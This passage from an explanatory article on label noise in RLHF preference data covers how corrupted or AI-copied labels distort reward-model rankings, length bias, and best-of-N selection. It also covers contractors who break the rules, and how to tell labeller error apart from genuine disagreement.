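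The main harm from corrupted labels is that they change how the model ranks responses. At 10% corruption, the smaller model's ranking changed on 11% of test pairs but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss almost all of these changes. Wu could detect the corruption statistically by comparing the models with clean ones, but developers rarely have a clean model.

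These are small reward models, and label errors may affect larger ones less. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters also got worse gradually as the share of random labels rose, and fell to around chance only when every label was random. Its safety judgments degraded least. Wu also added corrupted labels to a dataset, HH-RLHF, that already contained errors. Wu estimates the original error rate at 10–15%, while the 75% estimate above implies a rate closer to 25%.

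### Errors on close pairs

Real labellers make more mistakes when two answers are close. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a wrong label as depending on the pair's content, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Wu therefore reversed 30% of the labels in two ways. Reversing the pairs with the smallest reward margins changed the smaller model's verdict on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as reversing a random half of all labels. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins changed 23%.

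Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply most of what a reward model learns. Once the model has learned an obvious difference, correct labels on clear pairs hardly change it. The training update from a correct label is weighted 0.05 if the better answer's reward already leads by 3, and 0.5 if the two rewards are equal. Obvious differences also recur in many other pairs, whose correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones. Little else in the data teaches the subtle distinctions found in close pairs.

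This is only part of an explanation, because a wrong label on that same clear pair pulls with a strength of 0.95, almost twice that of a wrong label on a level pair. The result also fits poorly with the finding of Wang, Zheng and colleagues that a reward model learned almost nothing from near-equal pairs, whether or not they flipped the labels. In addition, Wu reversed every label among the closest pairs, whereas a labeller who guessed on the closest 30% would get about half of them right. That would leave 15% of all labels wrong, but the errors would not consistently teach the model the wrong preference. The experiment is a good reason to check close pairs carefully, but it probably overstates the harm from honest uncertainty.

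### Why length takes over, and why best-of-N looks fine

The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels reversed. Noise probably obscures subtler qualities such as accuracy and tact first, because they take many consistent labels to learn, while length is easy to pick up from the text.

At 50% corruption the labels contain no information, and the scores bunch together near zero. Longer answers still tended to score slightly higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between score and length. (Wu compares this with the clean model's 0.16, but the 0.16 is a different kind of correlation.) Since the labels no longer favoured long answers, this preference probably comes from how the network processes longer texts.

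Tiny differences in score are enough to change which answer best-of-N selects, because it always takes the highest-scoring one. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each corrupted reward model to select the best from up to 64, and scored the selected answers with a clean reward model. Answers selected by the clean model scored 0.335 points higher than a random answer, while those selected by the model trained on 50% corrupted labels scored no higher than random, even though that model's own scores for them rose steadily with N.

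The rewards were bound to rise, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average larger than the highest of four, even if the numbers are random. For scores that follow a bell curve, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A developer therefore can't infer anything about quality from a rising reward without independent confirmation.

Wu's clean reward model is not fully independent either. It was trained on the same dataset, was only about two-thirds accurate on held-out labels, and had a mild preference for length. The gain of 0.335 therefore partly measures how well a model trained on these labels agrees with itself. The experiment shows that corruption destroys whatever the clean model had learned, but measuring how much real quality was lost would require human ratings of the selected answers.

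### Contractors who let AI do the work

Labels can also be wrong because the people who submitted them never made the judgment. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several possible replies. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

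A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. According to an internal document, such projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

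The rules forbid contractors to use AI. Other contractors review their work and may not use AI either, including Grammarly, translation tools and AI detectors. The document calls the detectors unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and must not tell anyone what made them suspicious.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which hires people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. OpenAI declined to comment, according to extracts in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

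A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst answer. The contractor doubted this made much difference when hundreds of others were rating the same kind of output.

The reporting relies on internal documents and anonymous sources, and gives no count of dismissals or affected labels. However, Futurism reports that a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs.

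It is unknown how many annotators covertly use AI to choose preference labels, because the evidence mostly concerns written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen AI-written ones. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that roughly a third of crowdworkers used AI. The most common warning signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64% of the 44 researchers. A preference label is a single click and has no style, so an annotator who copies a chatbot's choice and waits a minute before submitting it leaves almost no evidence of AI use.

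The fourth contractor is probably right about the small effect of sabotage, but covert AI use is a bigger problem. Suppose 52% of careful labellers prefer the shorter of two answers, and 10% of the workforce breaks the rules. The shorter answer's share of the labels depends on how they break them:

- if they click at random, it gets 51.8%;
- if they deliberately pick the answer they think is worse, it gets 51.6%;
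- if they all ask a chatbot that prefers the longer answer, it gets 46.8%, and the longer answer wins.

Like random error, the first two weaken the signal without reversing it. The third adds an AI judge's systematic error to labels the developer paid for as human. As with openly AI-assisted labels, it also makes AI judges look better when they are tested against those labels.

Some of these copied labels may still be better than the ones a bored contractor would have given. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had crowdworkers and AI models categorise texts from published research. The AI models agreed with the original human coders more than the crowdworkers did. However, categorising texts is a more clearly defined task than choosing between answers. A developer who wanted AI labels could also have bought them directly for far less.

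### Error and disagreement

Labellers can disagree without any of them making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Labellers clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people could reasonably prefer either answer.

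The researchers examined samples of these pairs and found that more than three-quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. A disagreement could have several causes, so one that involved a difference in taste could also involve a careless label.

From the labels alone, a reward model can't distinguish a 60–40 split caused by differing tastes from one where everyone prefers the same answer and 40% of the labels are wrong. If the split is genuine, correcting for random error exaggerates the majority. For example, assuming a flip rate of 20% raises the majority from 60% to 67%.

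Repeated labels can help separate random error from real differences in preference. If two people have identical preferences and each makes random errors, they should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier choices. If labellers match themselves on 80% of pairs but match one another on only 65%, random error can't explain the gap. Most preference datasets don't include repeated labels, although a small number would be cheap to collect.

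How to interpret disagreement between labellers also depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Labellers may extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, in which case a labeller who departs from that judgment is wrong. They may provide evidence, in which case disagreement about a fact means somebody is mistaken, but disagreement about what a community finds offensive is part of the evidence. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, in which case high agreement isn't a sensible goal. Coyne recommends splitting the task by role. For a medical answer, doctors could check the facts and a representative group of patients could judge the tone.

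Even experts sometimes disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements about the safety of mental health answers to their different professional frameworks.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging such differences produces a model for an "average user" who may not exist. In her example, 60% of labellers prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Training can widen this split. With β at 0.1, a model that started out giving each kind of answer half the time would end up giving direct answers 98% of the time, so the 40% would almost never get the kind they prefer.

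She proposes instead that models learn each user's preferences for style, tone and detail, while keeping accuracy and safety the same for everyone. She acknowledges that this could trap people in their existing views or make manipulation easier. It also requires stable preferences, and she replies that some, such as preferred style, are more stable than others. That is reasonable, but if a fifth of one person's labels are wrong, a model will need a fair number of them to learn that person's taste.

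Personal information alone is a poor substitute for those labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave three chatbots facts about the participants' lives and earlier requests. With ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without their information in 41.9%. When the instructions pushed the chatbots to personalise wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had picked pairs in which personal information made a large difference, so these cases may be harder than usual. AI judges that saw the same personal information chose the personalised answers substantially more often than the participants did.
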